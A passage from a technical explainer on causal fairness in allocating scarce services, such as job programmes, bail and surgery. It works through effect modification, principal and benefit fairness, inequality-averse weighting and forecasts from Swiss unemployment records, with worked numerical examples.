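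If a service may not use group membership, it has to sort by τ(X) = E[Y(0) − Y(1) | X]. The same derivation then fails at the inner average, because E[Y(0) − Y(1) | X, G] may differ from τ(X). The condition is guaranteed if group is not an effect modifier given X, meaning that people with the same recorded characteristics gain equally on average in both groups.

The employment office's 300 jobseekers with some gaps in their record, 180 women and 120 men, have an estimated effect of 20 points. Suppose the course lowers the risk by 25 points for people without care duties and by 10 points for people with them, because they miss sessions. The office does not record care duties, which 90 of the women and 10 of the men have. The average effect over all 300 is still 20 points, but it is 17.5 points for the women and 23.75 for the men. When the effects were equal, reserving 100 places for women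 and 100 for men left the gap at 7.6 points. With these unequal effects, the same reservation widens the gap to 8.85 points if places are drawn at random within each group.

If the office started to record care duties, a group-blind estimate would satisfy the condition again. Whether that kind of repair works depends on why group and effect are related. VanderWeele and Robins, in *Four Types of Effect Modification*, distinguish four reasons, which job programmes can illustrate:

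- Direct: employers discount a certificate when a member of one group holds it, so the course does less for that group.
- Indirect: gender affects who has care duties, and care duties affect how much people gain.
- By proxy: an office assigns people to a language group according to how well they speak the language of the course, and it is the fluency that matters.
- By common cause: parents' migration influences both a person's citizenship and their fluency.

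Recording care duties or fluency solves the last three, but not discrimination by employers. Where employers discriminate, only an estimate that uses group membership can be right for both groups.

An analyst can sometimes gauge how much unrecorded characteristics modify a treatment effect. *One-Step weighting to generalize and transport treatment effect estimates* (2022) reweights the participants in a health study to resemble other populations on recorded characteristics. For a White population, this produced small but positive effect estimates. If the intervention should not have worked for White men at all, then race modifies the effect in ways the recorded characteristics don't capture. The paper suggests using the gap between the estimate and zero as a bound on unrecorded effect modification in the other populations. This bound is a heuristic, because the error could be larger in those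 populations.

### What Imai and Jiang assume about groups

Imai and Jiang give a reason to expect that some set of characteristics would make group irrelevant. They assume that there are variables W such that group is independent of principal stratum given W:

G ⊥ R | W,

where R is the principal stratum and ⊥ reads "is independent of". In the example of the judge, G is race and W has three parts: historical processes such as slavery and the Jim Crow laws, the characteristics of the arrestee's parents, and the arrestee's own experiences. All three influence whether someone is safe, preventable or dangerous. Race is related to all three but has no direct influence on the stratum. Imai and Jiang treat this as close to an axiom, that belonging to a racial group does not make anyone inherently more dangerous.

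This assumption is stronger than the condition needs. It makes the two potential outcomes jointly independent of group given W, so both the baseline risk and the distribution of effects are the same for the two groups given W. If the recorded characteristics X include all of W, a group-blind estimated effect therefore satisfies the condition. In practice X does not include all of W. An employment office records schooling, age and past claims, but has no measure of history or of most of what a person has lived through.

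A second difficulty is that an axiom about people does not determine how others treat them. Long-term unemployment depends on employers, and a new arrest depends on the police. If either responds to race itself, race directly affects the recorded outcome, even after accounting for every past experience.

The assumption can be partly checked. Under monotonicity and unconfoundedness, an analyst can estimate each stratum's share in each group and compare these shares among people with the same characteristics W. Imai and Jiang also warn that their result does not by itself justify conditioning on W, because a rule that is fair given a characteristic can still discriminate against a group if that characteristic is a close proxy for group.

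### Sorting by baseline risk

Most services sort by risk, so the most important case in practice is S = r, where r is a person's true baseline risk. The condition holds if the effect depends on risk alone, through the same function in both groups. Two familiar models have this property.

Under a constant relative reduction, help removes the same fraction k of everyone's risk. The risk with help is (1 − k)r, so the effect is

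r − (1 − k)r = kr.

Under a constant odds ratio, help multiplies everyone's odds of the bad outcome, r/(1 − r), by the same number θ, which is below 1 if help works. Converting the new odds back into a probability gives a risk with help of θr/(1 − r + θr). The effect is therefore

r − θr/(1 − r + θr) = (1 − θ)r(1 − r)/(1 − r + θr).

Neither expression contains G. Two people with the same r have the same expected gain, whatever their group. The two models have very different implications for who gains most, however:

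| Baseline risk | Effect if help cuts risk by 25% | Effect if help halves the odds |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.5 points | 4.7 points |
| 30% | 7.5 points | 12.4 points |
| 50% | 12.5 points | 16.7 points |
| 70% | 17.5 points | 16.2 points |
| 90% | 22.5 points | 8.2 points |

With a constant relative reduction in risk, the people at highest risk gain most, so the risk-based and effect-based rules coincide. With a constant odds ratio θ, the effect is largest at a baseline risk of r = 1/(1 + √θ), or about 59% when θ is 0.5. In that example, a rule that starts with people at 90% risk gives its first places to people who gain about half as much as those at 59%. In both cases, groups gain equally at a given risk, but this does not mean that risk is a good guide to who gains most.

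Some medical treatments reduce risk by roughly the same proportion in different patients. Colnet, Josse and colleagues (2023), in *Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference*, use data on drugs for high blood pressure, in which treated patients had 0.6 times the stroke risk of untreated ones at both mild and moderate blood pressure. The absolute reduction still varied, from 0.6 percentage points for patients with a baseline risk of 1.5% to 8 points for those with a risk of 20%. Because the gap between groups is a difference between two rates, it is the absolute effect that must not depend on group within a stratum.

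Philipona, Mainetti and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating heterogeneous treatment effects from randomised trials*, show that a model can easily impose the wrong relationship between risk and treatment effect. They imagine a treatment that halves everyone's risk and fit a logistic regression, the standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, with a single treatment term. This model assumes a constant odds ratio, so it predicts the largest effects at medium risk and very small ones at high risk, where the true effects are largest. Allowing the treatment term to vary with risk removes most of the error. They also cite a reanalysis of 32 large clinical trials that found substantial differences in effect between patients at different predicted risk.

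That evidence shows that effects vary with risk, but not that they depend on risk alone. Philipona and colleagues call a characteristic a pure effect modifier if it changes the effect of treatment but is unrelated to baseline risk. People with the same risk can differ in such a characteristic, and if it is more common in one group than another, the condition fails. Philipona and colleagues believe that such characteristics are very rare in clinical practice. It is harder to be confident of this for job programmes, where a local shortage of welders could greatly affect the value of a welding course but have little effect on who is out of work. The study of American unemployment claimants is also evidence against a simple dependence on risk, since it found that predicted time on benefits was generally unrelated to the programme's effect.

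There is still a statistical argument for using risk. Philipona and colleagues simulated trials with six patient characteristics and compared two ways of predicting each patient's treatment effect. One lets the effect vary only with predicted risk, and the other lets it vary with every characteristic separately. With 500 participants, the risk approach was at least as accurate in every scenario, even when its assumptions were false. With 5,000, the flexible approach was more accurate in about half the scenarios and the risk approach in about a quarter. A service with a small trial may therefore get more accurate estimates from the risk approach, even if it knows the assumptions are false. However, these results concern errors over all patients, and an approach that is accurate for the whole sample can still be inaccurate for one group.

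### Where risk strata fail

In the worked example's low-risk stratum, the relative effect of help differs by group. Both groups have a baseline risk of 30%, but help removes 42% of that risk in the group behind and 22.5% in the other group. In the high-risk stratum, it removes about 11% in each. The difference would remain even if the risk score were perfectly accurate for both groups, because the score doesn't measure the effect of help. Courts that supervise defendants by risk score, like those in Cook County, have the same reason to ask whether supervision works equally well for Black and white defendants with equal scores.

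The condition can also fail because the score is inaccurate. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) compares estimates of diabetes risk based only on age and body mass index with estimates that also use race. The race-blind estimates are too low for Asian patients and too high for White patients. Suppose an Asian patient and a White patient both have a race-blind score of 10%, but their true risks are 14% and 8%, and preventive treatment cuts everyone's risk by a quarter. Treatment then lowers the Asian patient's risk by 3.5 percentage points and the White patient's by 2, even though its effect depends only on true risk.

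Finally, services usually sort people into risk bands rather than by exact risk. The Flemish service, for example, has a priority band for everyone with less than a 35% chance of finding work. Suppose help cuts everyone's risk by 25%, and a band covers risks from 40% to 60%. If the band's members from the worse-off group have a mean risk of 55% and those from the other group 45%, help lowers their risk by an average of 0.25 × 55 = 13.75 points and 0.25 × 45 = 11.25 points. The effect is the same for both groups at any exact risk, but within the band it differs by 2.5 points on average.

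Under a constant relative reduction, this kind of failure cannot exceed k times the width of the band, here 5 points, and the higher-risk group always gains more. Under a constant odds ratio, the lower-risk group can gain more. If help halves the odds and the top band contains members of one group at 95% risk and members of the other at 85%, the group at 95% gains 4.5 points and the group at 85% gains 11.1. Narrower bands reduce the problem in both cases but leave fewer people in each band, which makes the effects harder to estimate.

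Bands of a correct group-aware estimated effect are safer than bands of risk. If a band covers effects from 15 to 25 points, the two groups' average effects within it can differ by at most 10 points. Risk bands set no comparable limit, because people with similar risk can have very different effects.

### Testing the condition

The direct test splits each stratum into treated and untreated members of each group. The effect in each group is the rate of the bad outcome among untreated members minus the rate among treated members. The difference between the two effects is the treatment-by-group interaction, and the condition implies that it is zero in every stratum. In a randomised trial, this comparison is valid as it stands. In ordinary records, it also requires unconfoundedness within each group. If caseworkers use unrecorded information more for one group than for the other, the estimated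 interaction can be nonzero even when the true interaction is zero.

The interaction adds up the uncertainty of four averages. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) gives its variance as

σ²₁₁/n₁₁ + σ²₁₀/n₁₀ + σ²₀₁/n₀₁ + σ²₀₀/n₀₀,

where each term is the variance of the outcome in one cell divided by the number of people in it. The smallest cell dominates the sum, so a trial with thousands of participants may be uninformative if only a few dozen of them are treated members of a minority.

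In the low-risk stratum of the worked example, the two groups' effects are 12.7 and 6.75 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance level, a trial would need about 1,660 people in each cell, or some 6,650 in this stratum alone. Detecting the stratum's average effect of 9.3 points takes about 680. *Utilising high-dimensional data in randomised clinical trials* (2023) shows that if the interaction is as large as the overall effect and one group makes up a share r of the sample, a trial to detect the interaction must be 1/(r(1 − r)) times as large as one that tests only the overall effect. That is 4 times as large for equal groups and 11 times when one group is a tenth of the sample. If the interaction is half as large as the overall effect, these multiples quadruple.

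Few trials are that big. *Challenges and Solutions to Pre- and Post-Randomization Subgroup Analyses* describes a hypothetical cancer trial of 240 patients, enough for an 80% chance of detecting the overall effect. If the drug worked only for patients with high-grade tumours, the trial would have a 48% chance of detecting the difference between tumour grades. *Subgroup analyses in confirmatory clinical trials* therefore cautions that a test that finds no interaction can give a false sense of consistency. *Individualised treatment effects of corticosteroids in IgA nephropathy*, a study of a kidney disease, found no significant difference in effect by race or ethnicity (p = 0.4) but noted that its analysis was underpowered, particularly for Chinese patients, so the effects could be equal or quite unequal.

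A better test for this purpose starts from the hypothesis that the effects differ by more than some tolerable amount, and concludes that they are consistent only if the data reject it. *Testing for subgroup treatment effect consistency in the Cox model* (2026) develops such tests for trials that record the time until an event, and allows the relative effects in two subgroups to differ by up to a factor of two. In simulated trials with 800 participants, 80% of whom had no recorded event, the true effects differed by a factor of only 1.25. The new test confirmed consistency in 33% of these trials when the subgroups were equally large and in 18% when they were not.

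Whether treatment effects appear to depend on group can also vary with the effect measure. According to *Assessing subgroup effects with binary data*, tests of interaction on risk differences, risk ratios and odds ratios can give very different results for the same trial, and researchers should choose in advance the measure they expect to be most similar between subgroups. That is sensible advice for a doctor who wants to apply one number to many patients, but analyzing the outcome gap requires the risk difference, even if the risk ratio varies less between subgroups.

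Odds ratios are particularly misleading within bands. In a constructed example from Colnet and colleagues, the odds ratio is 0.17 among both women and men but 0.26 for the two together, with no confounding. A band likewise pools people at different risks, so two groups could have the same odds ratio at every exact risk but different odds ratios in the band because their risks are spread differently inside it.

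Persson and colleagues propose a test for services that already have a model of effects. For each group, they subtract the average effect measured in an experiment from the average effect the model predicts, and test whether the difference is zero. Running the test doesn't require knowing how the model works. They tried it on an experiment at Booking.com, a travel website, which offered some users a free benefit with their hotel booking and had 18.5 million sessions in each arm. The model's predictions varied much less between countries than the measured effects did. A model can pass this test even if the condition is false, because overestimates in one stratum can offset underestimates in another. A model that overstates everyone's effect by the same amount fails the test even though the condition holds, since people with equal predictions still gain equally on average whatever their group.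 To check the condition itself, a service that sorts by predicted effect would have to compare the two groups' measured effects within each band of predictions, where it would again have too few people.

### Equal effects without equal shares or equal outcomes

Even when treatment effects are exactly equal across groups within each stratum, the groups can receive help at different rates. In Plecko and Bareinboim's example, doctors can operate on half of their cancer patients. Surgery raises the chance of surviving two years by w/3 for men and women alike, where w is the severity of the illness on a scale from 0 to 1. The doctors operate on everyone with w above one half. But women go to regular screening and are diagnosed earlier, so most of them have milder illness. As a result, 75% of the men and 25% of the women receive surgery.

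Their equations also determine how the gap changes, with death within two years as the bad outcome. Without surgery, 63.3% of the men and 56.7% of the women die, so men are behind by 6.7 points. Under the rule, men's death rate falls by 19.4 points to 43.9% and women's by 5.6 points to 51.1%, which puts women behind by 7.2 points. At every level of severity, surgery helps men and women equally and the rule treats them identically. The gap reverses because men are more common at the levels where surgery helps most.

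## Fairness criteria that compare people with the same expected benefit

Whether the doctors in the cancer example treat men and women equally depends on which patients one compares. Equally ill men and women have the same chance of surgery, but among the patients whose lives surgery would save, the doctors operate on seven in eight of the men and half of the women. Researchers have based a fairness criterion on each comparison. Benefit fairness compares people with the same expected gain, and principal fairness compares people whom the decision would actually affect in the same way.

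### Principal fairness

Imai and Jiang call a rule principally fair if, within each principal stratum R, the decision does not depend on group:

P(T = 1 | R, G) = P(T = 1 | R).

Their numerical example has the judge deciding on 500 arrestees in each of two groups, with T = 1 for detention.

| Stratum | Commits a new crime | Detained in group A | Detained in group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | Either way | 120 of 150 (80%) | 80 of 100 (80%) |
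| Preventable | Only if released | 70 of 140 (50%) | 80 of 160 (50%) |
| Backlash | Only if detained | 30 of 60 (50%) | 20 of 40 (50%) |
| Safe | Never | 30 of 150 (20%) | 40 of 200 (20%) |
| All | | 250 of 500 (50%) | 220 of 500 (44%) |

The judge detains the same percentage of both groups in every stratum, so the decisions are principally fair. Group A still has the higher overall detention rate, because more of its members are dangerous and the judge detains dangerous people most often. An auditor who only had the recorded outcomes might suspect discrimination, because among arrestees who committed a new crime, the judge had detained 60% in group A and 50% in group B. Imai and Jiang prove that if the strata are equally common in the two groups, a principally fair rule gives both groups the same detention rate, overall and among people with the same recorded outcome. They think equally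 common strata are unlikely in many applications, because past discrimination can make some strata more common in one group than in another.

Decisions can satisfy principal fairness and still widen the outcome gap. If the judge released everyone, 58% of group A and 52% of group B would commit a new crime. Under the judge's decisions the rates are 50% and 40%, so the gap widens from 6 points to 10. Group B gains more because it has more preventable members and fewer in the backlash stratum. The criterion also permits waste. The judge detains dangerous arrestees most often, although in this example detaining them prevents no crimes.

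If help harms nobody and unconfoundedness holds, an analyst can estimate how many of the people who could be helped actually get help. Imai and Jiang's formula for this share comes to

gain(g) / average effect in group g.

In the example with 60 places for 200 people, a lottery reaches 30% of those who could be helped in each group. The effect-based rule reaches 71% of them in the group that is behind (8 / 11.2) and 56% in the other group (4 / 7.2), so it is not principally fair, though it reaches more of them in each group than the lottery.

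### Benefit fairness

Plecko and Bareinboim object that principal fairness takes the viewpoint of someone who knows how each patient would respond. They imagine an oracle who tells doctors that surgery would save 100 men and 100 women. With 100 operations available, the doctors could fairly choose 50 of each. Real doctors know only how ill the patients are. Severe illness predicts a larger benefit, and more men are severely ill, so doctors who operate on the most severe cases will reach a larger share of the men they could save than of the women. To equalize the shares, they would sometimes have to pass over a man for a woman who can expect to gain less.

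Their alternative applies the same test to the estimated effect, which doctors can calculate. With τ as the group-aware estimated effect, a rule is benefit-fair if, for every value s of τ,

P(T = 1 | τ = s, G = 1) = P(T = 1 | τ = s, G = 0).

They also give an algorithm that satisfies this condition:

1. Estimate τ for every kind of person.
2. If there are enough places for everyone with a positive τ, treat all of them and nobody else.
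3. If places are scarce, find the cut-off at which they run out and treat everyone above it.
4. Give the remaining places by lottery to people exactly at the cut-off, with the same odds in each group.

In the example with 200 people, suppose there are 100 places instead of 60. The 60 people with effects of 20 points all get one. That leaves 40 places for the 80 people with effects of 8 points, who each have a chance of one half. Each group has 40 of these 80 people, so about 20 from each group get one of the remaining places.

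Plecko and Bareinboim prove that the algorithm's allocation is benefit-fair and that no rule with the same budget averts more bad outcomes. The number of bad outcomes averted is the number of people treated of each kind times their effect, summed over all kinds, so each place should go to the person with the largest remaining effect. People at the cut-off all have the same effect, so the algorithm can choose among them by lottery without changing the total.

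However, another rule may avert as many bad outcomes and leave a smaller gap. If the group with worse outcomes got all 40 remaining places, the rule would still avert 15.2 bad outcomes, but the gap would fall to 2.8 points instead of 6. That rule is not benefit-fair, because people with the same 8-point effect would have different chances of getting a place depending on their group.

Plecko and Bareinboim also tried the method on hospital records of 50,827 intensive-care patients in Boston, 10.6% of whom went on a ventilator. They measured benefit by blood oxygen levels in the following hours. Men were 2.2 percentage points more likely than women to get a ventilator, and women were less likely to get one at every level of estimated benefit. With the same number of ventilators, the benefit-fair rule cut the overall difference to 0.9 points. Some difference remained because men were older and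 more severely ill. The finding that women were undertreated depends on unconfoundedness, so it could partly reflect something doctors saw that is missing from the records.

### Where the criteria conflict

The table below uses the cancer example to show what is lost by meeting each criterion. In every row, the doctors operate on half of all patients. Every rule except the lottery starts with the most severe cases within each sex.

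| Rule | Men, women operated on | Men, women reached among those surgery would save | Men's, women's death rate | Deaths averted per 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same severity cut-off | 75%, 25% | 88%, 50% | 43.9%, 51.1% | 125 |
| Equal reach | 57%, 43% | 72%, 72% | 47.3%, 48.6% | 120 |
| Equal shares | 50%, 50% | 65%, 79% | 49.0%, 47.9% | 116 |
| Lottery | 50%, 50% | 50%, 50% | 52.2%, 51.1% | 83 |

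Using the same cut-off for everyone is benefit-fair and saves the most lives, but it gives men and women unequal shares of the operations and unequal reach. Equalising reach requires a cut-off of about 0.65 for men and 0.35 for women. A woman with a severity of 0.4 then gets surgery that raises her chance of survival by 13 percentage points, while a man with a severity of 0.6 does not get surgery that would raise his by 20. This rule is still not fully principally fair, because 52% of the men who would survive with or without surgery get it, compared with 38% of such women.

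The lottery is principally fair and benefit-fair and gives equal shares, but it averts a third fewer deaths than the common cut-off. Men's and women's death rates are both higher under the lottery than under the rules that equalise reach or shares. Women's death rate is 51.1% under both the lottery and the common cut-off, so the additional deaths averted by the common cut-off are all among men.

### When the benefit itself reflects discrimination

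Benefit fairness takes the size of each person's benefit as given. Suppose a training course would lower men's risk of long-term unemployment by 20 points but women's by only 10, because employers discount the certificate when a woman holds it. An effect-based rule would then fill the course with men and still be benefit-fair.

For such cases, Plecko and Bareinboim propose tracing why the groups' benefits differ by splitting the difference into a direct effect of the protected characteristic, an indirect effect through things it influences, such as severity, and an association due to common causes. In the cancer example, the 50-point difference in surgery rates is entirely indirect, because it comes from women's earlier diagnosis. The decision-maker then judges which pathways are unfair and can correct for them in one of two ways.

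The causal correction replaces each person's benefit with what it would have been without the unfair pathway. For women with cancer, this means estimating how ill each woman would be if women's cancers were diagnosed as late as men's, assuming the order of severity among women stays the same. If half of the patients get surgery, this gives the equal-shares rule in the table. The other correction keeps the real benefits but uses different cut-offs for men and women, so their treatment rates differ by no more than a chosen limit. With a limit of 20 percentage points, the doctors would operate on men who gain at least 21 points and women who gain at least 12, or about 60% of the men and 40% of the women.

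The two corrections choose the same people if they allow the same difference in treatment rates and removing the pathway does not change the order of benefits within either group. But the causal correction is optimal only in a hypothetical world without that pathway. In the real world, the equal-shares rule gives surgery to women who would gain 10 to 17 points instead of men who would gain 17 to 24. That is hard to justify in this example, where women benefit less because they are less ill.

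The case for a correction is stronger when the smaller benefit results from mistreatment, as with the discounted certificates. If 200 places were split equally between men and women, the course would prevent 30 cases of long-term unemployment, compared with 40 if all the places went to men. The correction would give women a fair share of the places, but employers would still discount their certificates.

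### Trade-offs in school funding

He, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Inherent Trade-offs in the Fair Allocation of Treatments*, studied how far a policymaker can narrow an outcome gap while treating groups alike. They used records of about 2,000 US counties and counted a county as treated if its school funding was above the median. The outcome was the mean test score, in standard deviations, and the two groups were counties with above-median and below-median shares of Black households. They used machine learning to sort the counties into strata with similar estimated effects of funding, then searched for the allocation that raised scores most while keeping the score gap below a chosen limit.

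When both groups of counties had to get the same treatment rate within each stratum, some limits on the gap were impossible to meet, and more became impossible as the budget covered fewer counties. The example with 200 people has the same obstacle, since no rule that treats the groups alike within each row can bring the gap below 6 points. Allowing higher treatment rates for counties with more Black households made smaller gaps possible and, when the limit was strict, also raised the average score.

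In one comparison, the policymaker could fund 40% of counties and had to keep the gap within 0.25 standard deviations. With equal treatment, the money went mainly to counties in California, Texas and Georgia. With preferential treatment, counties in Louisiana, Mississippi, Alabama and the Carolinas were also very likely to get funding.

As expected, preferential treatment did at least as well, because removing a constraint can't make the best allocation worse. How much it helps depends on the estimated effects, which are uncertain here. They are valid only if the recorded features capture everything that affects both a county's funding and its scores, which is a strong assumption with only 19 county averages.

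### Decisions that change who qualifies later

The criteria so far apply to a single round of decisions. Lear and Zhang (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies*, consider repeated decisions such as loans, where one decision affects a person's credit score and so their chances of getting later loans. They call a policy fair in the long term if both groups can expect the same total gain in qualifications over the whole period.

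They split any difference in total gains into three parts. One comes from the immediate effects of the decisions, one from their delayed effects through people's later situations, and one from changes that would have happened anyway. The immediate part is the difference between the groups in

average of (chance of treatment × effect),

taken over all the situations that members of each group pass through. It is the difference between the two groups' gains from the gap identity, added up over time.

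If the effect depends only on a person's situation and not on their group, a benefit-fair policy treats people in the same situation alike. Lear and Zhang conclude that benefit fairness is then associated with a smaller immediate difference in gains and, more loosely, with groups becoming more alike. The immediate difference disappears only if each group also has the same distribution of effects across the situations it passes through. The cancer example does not meet this condition because more men are severely ill.

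Equal gains leave any initial gap between groups unchanged, so Lear and Zhang extend their measure to include the groups' initial difference in qualifications. They also suggest defining qualification gains so that the benefit does not depend on group. This makes the goals easier to reconcile, but people's real gains stay the same if it only changes how gains are scored.

In simulated lending, their two methods left smaller differences in qualification gains than three existing methods did. One of the two also penalised departures from benefit fairness. A stronger penalty reduced the immediate difference in gains, but adding the penalty tended to lower the bank's profit.

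### The claim of the worst-off

Fairness criteria that compare people with equal benefits do not help choose between people whose benefits differ. In the jobseeker example, the effect-based rule gives all 200 places to people with some gaps in their record, who gain 20 points, and none to people with long spells out of work, who are worst off but gain only 5. One may object that the worst off have the first claim on help, even if they gain less from it.

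The objection draws on prioritarianism, the view, defended by the philosopher Derek Parfit, that a benefit matters more the worse off the person who gets it. A defender of the effect-based rule can reply that worse-off people have a claim to be helped, and that a place on the course may not help them. If training harms nobody, giving the 200 places to the worst-off prevents 10 cases of long-term unemployment, and the course makes no difference to whether the other 190 people become long-term unemployed. Those 190 would have more reason to ask for a different programme than for a place on this one.

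This reply only partly answers the objection, because the 10 people are still helped. The remaining disagreement is about how much more a gain should count when it goes to someone worse off. Here, preventing a case among the worst-off would have to count more than four times as much as preventing one in the other group.

Körtner and Bach (2026), in *Inequality-Averse Outcome-Based Matching*, build such weights into the allocation rule. Let μⱼ be the good outcome that person j can expect under a given allocation, such as months in work. The rule chooses the allocation that maximises the sum over all people of

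μⱼ^(1−ε) / (1 − ε),

or of log μⱼ when ε = 1. The number ε, chosen by the policymaker, sets how much inequality matters. A small gain for a person at level μ has a weight of μ^(−ε). At ε = 0 all gains count equally and the rule is effect-based. As ε grows, the rule comes close to caring only about the worst-off.

Applied to the jobseekers, with μ as the chance of avoiding long-term unemployment, training raises μ from 0.30 to 0.35 for people with long spells out of work and from 0.50 to 0.70 for people with some gaps. The value of one place is then:

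| ε | Long spells out of work | Some gaps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 1.47 | 0.98 |

The places move to the people with long spells out of work once ε exceeds about 2.3. A policymaker who prefers the risk-based rule in this example must therefore be at least that averse to inequality, or have some other reason for the rule.

Körtner and Bach tested the rule on records of 62,475 people in Switzerland who registered as unemployed in 2003, reallocating the existing places on four types of programme. With ε = 0, the average predicted gain over no programme was 0.90 months of work, and the quarter with the worst prospects gained 1.91 months. With ε = 1, the average fell only to 0.85 months, while the worst-off quarter gained 2.48. The average fell so little because the programmes with scarce places tended to help the worst-off most. Vocational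 training added 6.4 months for the worst-off quarter and nothing for the quarter with the best prospects. In simulations where the better-off gained most, the average fell more. All these figures come from the same model that chose the allocation, so they do not show what would happen if the service used the rule.

The rule does not use group membership, but it affects groups differently. Körtner and Bach compared foreigners whose native language was not German, French or Italian with everyone else. The foreigners had worse prospects, and raising ε from 0 to 1 increased their predicted gain from 1.09 to 1.47 months, while the others' gain fell from 0.84 to 0.64. This narrows the gap in months worked but makes the groups' gains less equal. The rule can also violate benefit fairness, because when two people would gain the same number of months, it favours the one with worse prospects. At a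 given benefit, it will therefore tend to treat more members of the worse-off group.

Kitagawa and Tetenov (2017), in *Equality-minded treatment choice*, instead weight people by how their outcome ranks after treatment. They designed the method for programmes that affect incomes, where the government can't redistribute the gains afterwards. *Policy Learning with α-Expected Welfare* gives the weights for a common family of such objectives. A person at rank t, from 0 for the poorest to 1 for the richest, gets a weight of (k − 1)(1 − t)^(k−2). If k = 2, everyone counts equally. If k = 3, the poorest person has a weight of 2, the person in the middle 1 and the richest 0. Since each person's weight depends on everyone else's outcome, there is no simple formula for the best rule. Kitagawa and Tetenov estimate it by searching a restricted set of rules, and apply the method to data from a large American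 job-training study.

*Policy Learning with α-Expected Welfare* (2025) proposes maximising the average outcome of the worst-off people, defined as a chosen share of the population. This is easier to explain, but it ignores inequality within that group.

When the outcome is yes-or-no, such as long-term unemployment, ranking people by their final outcomes gives no priority to those at high risk. Everyone who becomes long-term unemployed shares the lowest rank, and each case prevented moves one person from the lowest rank to the highest. Welfare then depends only on the number of cases, so the best rule is again to allocate help by estimated effect. To give priority to people at high risk, a service has to weight their prospects instead of their final outcomes, as in the jobseeker calculation above.

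How much weight the worst-off should get may also depend on overall welfare. *Endogenous Inequality Aversion* (2026) studies welfare measures for triage that behave almost like a sum of benefits when overall welfare is low and give more priority to the worst-off when it is high. This fits the common intuition that doctors in a disaster should save as many people as they can.

Viviano and Bradic (2020), in *Fair Policy Targeting*, avoid choosing weights in advance. They point out that a simple sum of gains weights each group by its size, so a small minority has little influence on the total. Their method first keeps only the rules under which neither group could gain more without the other gaining less, then picks the least unfair of these by whatever measure the policymaker prefers. This rules out levelling down, because the first step removes any rule that leaves places empty when they could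 help someone.

The measure of unfairness then matters a great deal. Suppose two groups of 100 people have bad-outcome rates of 50% and 40%, and 60 places are available. Help lowers the risk by 10 points in the group behind and by 20 points in the other group. Every way of filling all 60 places passes the first step:

| Aim | Places (group behind, other) | Gains in points | Gap | Bad outcomes averted |
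|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most bad outcomes averted | 0, 60 | 0, 12 | 22 | 12 |
| Equal gains | 40, 20 | 4, 4 | 10 | 8 |
| Smallest gap | 60, 0 | 6, 0 | 4 | 6 |

A policymaker who measures unfairness by the difference in gains would choose the middle row and leave the outcome gap at 10 points. One who measures it by the outcome gap would give every place to the group with worse outcomes, and avert half as many bad outcomes as the effect-based rule.

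## Simulations on administrative records: job programmes and homelessness services

The examples so far assume the treatment effects are known. A service that wants to know how a new rule would change its outcome gaps has to estimate them, usually from records of whom it helped and what happened to them. Zezulka and Genin worked out when such records are enough, then used Swiss records to simulate several ways of allocating job programmes.

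### Predicting the result of an untried rule

Let D be what a jobseeker gets, either one of several programmes or none. "Old" and "new" mark the periods before and after the office changes its rule. Under five assumptions, the new rate of long-term unemployment in group g is the sum, over every combination of characteristics x and option d that occurs under the new rule, of

P_old(Y = 1 | G = g, X = x, D = d) × P_old(X = x | G = g) × P_new(D = d | G = g, X = x).

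The first factor is how often people of this kind became long-term unemployed under this option in the past, and the second is how common such people are in the group. The office can calculate both from its records. The third is how often the new rule gives such people this option, which the office can work out in advance if the rule is precise enough.

In the jobseeker example, the effect-based rule gives places to 200 of the 300 people with some gaps in their record. If women and men with gaps have the same two-in-three chance, the women's new rate is

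0.24 × 0.70 + 0.36 × (2/3 × 0.30 + 1/3 × 0.50) + 0.40 × 0.20 = 0.38.

The same sum for men gives 0.32, so the office would expect the gap to fall from 7.6 points to 6.

The five assumptions are:

- Consistency: this must hold both before and after the change.
- Unconfoundedness: this must also hold both before and after, among people of the same group with the same recorded characteristics. If software makes the new decisions alone, it holds by design after the change, but caseworkers who can override the software may act on things that are missing from the records.
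- No unprecedented decisions: this is the overlap condition, limited to what the new rule does. The rule may give a kind of person an option only if the old practice sometimes did.
- Stable effects: for people of the same group and characteristics, each option leads to the same rate of long-term unemployment as before. This covers the rates themselves as well as the differences between them, so a recession that raised everyone's risk by 5 points would violate it even if the programmes worked as well as ever.
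- No feedback: the mix of people who register as unemployed stays the same. Zezulka and Genin concede that this is strictly false, because some of the people a programme helps into work will lose their jobs again and come back with a different record. They expect the distortion to be small.

In the proof, the new rate is an average, over kinds of people and options, of the rates under the new rule. Because there is no feedback, the old mix of people can replace the new one. By consistency and unconfoundedness, each recorded rate equals the rate that everyone of that kind would have under that option. Because effects are stable, this rate also holds in the new period. The assumption about unprecedented decisions ensures that the old rate exists.

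A recession in the year of the change would make the forecast wrong, but Zezulka and Genin do not count this against the method, because they want to know the rule's effect with everything else held the same. The recession would have happened anyway.

### Displacement

Displacement of other applicants is a more serious threat because the programme itself causes it. Zezulka and Genin note that a programme that worked only by displacing others would have no effect if everyone received it.

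Displacement also changes the gap, and the direction depends on who loses out. In the worked example with 60 places for 200 people, the effect-based rule prevents 8 bad outcomes in the group that is behind and 4 in the other group, which leaves a gap of 6 points. If the places are on a training course, and one in four of the jobs that trainees gain would otherwise have gone to an untrained person, the net number of bad outcomes prevented falls from 12 to 9. If trainees displace members of their own group, the rates of bad outcomes become 44% in the group that is behind and 37% in the other, a gap of 7 points. If all three displaced people belong to the other group, the rates are 42% and 39%, a gap of 3 points.

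Ordinary records don't identify displaced people. They appear only as untrained people who did badly, so comparing trained with untrained people counts the harm to one group as part of the benefit to the other. This error grows with the size of the programme, so a forecast for a rule that reassigns existing places is safer than a forecast for one that adds many more. Zezulka and Genin make both kinds of forecast.

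### The Swiss records

Their data cover 100,120 people aged 24 to 55 who registered as unemployed in Switzerland in 2003. They kept only the German-speaking cantons, because the language regions assigned people to programmes differently. The records list someone who found a job in the second week as "no programme", just like someone whom a caseworker decided not to send on one. Counting the early job-finders would make "no programme" look more effective than it was. So the researchers gave each person without a programme an estimated start date and dropped the 5,076 who had found work before it.

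That left 64,296 people. The final model of outcomes was trained on half of them, and the simulation used the other 32,148. Long-term unemployment meant 12 unbroken months of unemployment from the start of the programme, or from the estimated start date.

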